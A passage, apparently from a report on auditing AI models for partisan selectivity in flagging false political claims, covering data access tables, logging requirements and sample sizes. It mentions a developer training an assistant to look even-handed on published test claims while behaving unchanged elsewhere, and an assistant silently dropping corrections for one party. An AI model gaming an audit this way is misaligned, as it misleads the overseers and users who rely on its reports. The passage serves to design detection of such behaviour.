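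The auditor can expose this tactic by reporting flag rates at each level of severity. Reporting the rates as well as the gap also shows whether a developer has simply cut corrections. The auditor should also keep part of the claim pool secret and replace it regularly. Otherwise, a developer could train the assistant to treat the published claims equally and leave its other behavior unchanged.

### Who can see the unflagged claims

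An outsider can run nearly all of this audit, but only on invented conversations. The results show how the assistant responds to the auditor's prompts, but they don't show how often real users bring up each party's false claims or how they word their requests.

| | Developer | Platform | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in private chats | Yes, if it stores the conversations | Only if it runs the assistant | No |
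| Public posts that nobody flagged | Only those the assistant received | Yes | Those still online |
| Checks that ended without a flag | Yes, if it logs them | Only if it runs the assistant | Rarely |
| How many people saw a claim | Not for most chats | Yes | Partly |
| Changes to the model | Yes | Only if it runs the assistant | Only what the developer announces |

Wack and Warren studied posts that users had questioned in January and February 2026. By August, 11.5% of those posts had been deleted, made private or removed. They recovered Grok's answers to about three-quarters of the questions. If one party's supporters delete their false posts more often after a correction, a pool built months later will lack many of the claims that the assistant flagged.

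Auditors can also see less of commercial models than of open ones. Of the seven that AlDahoul and Zaki tested, only GPT-4o provided the probabilities behind its answers. For the others, they had to ask for a rating from 0 to 100. They had no access to versions from before the final stages of training, so they couldn't tell whether training had caused what they saw.

To measure selection in real use, outsiders would need a random sample of everything the assistant processed, whether or not it flagged anything. For each claim, the log should contain:

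- the wording, the date and, for public posts, the number of views
- the model version and any standing instructions
- whether the assistant checked the claim, with its score or verdict
- whether it flagged the claim, drafted a correction and dropped it, or said nothing
- the filter or rule that stopped a correction, if there was one

The log doesn't need to record which claims are false or which party they help. Independent coders can judge both, and should do so without seeing what the assistant did.

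If 1% of private conversations contain a false political claim, finding 1,570 such claims per side takes at least 314,000 conversations. The developer could use a model to search for them, but a model that misses one party's false claims would also leave them out of the log, so people would have to read some of the conversations the model did not flag. To protect users, the developer could remove names and personal details, have outside coders work on its own systems, and let them publish only the counts for each party and level of severity.
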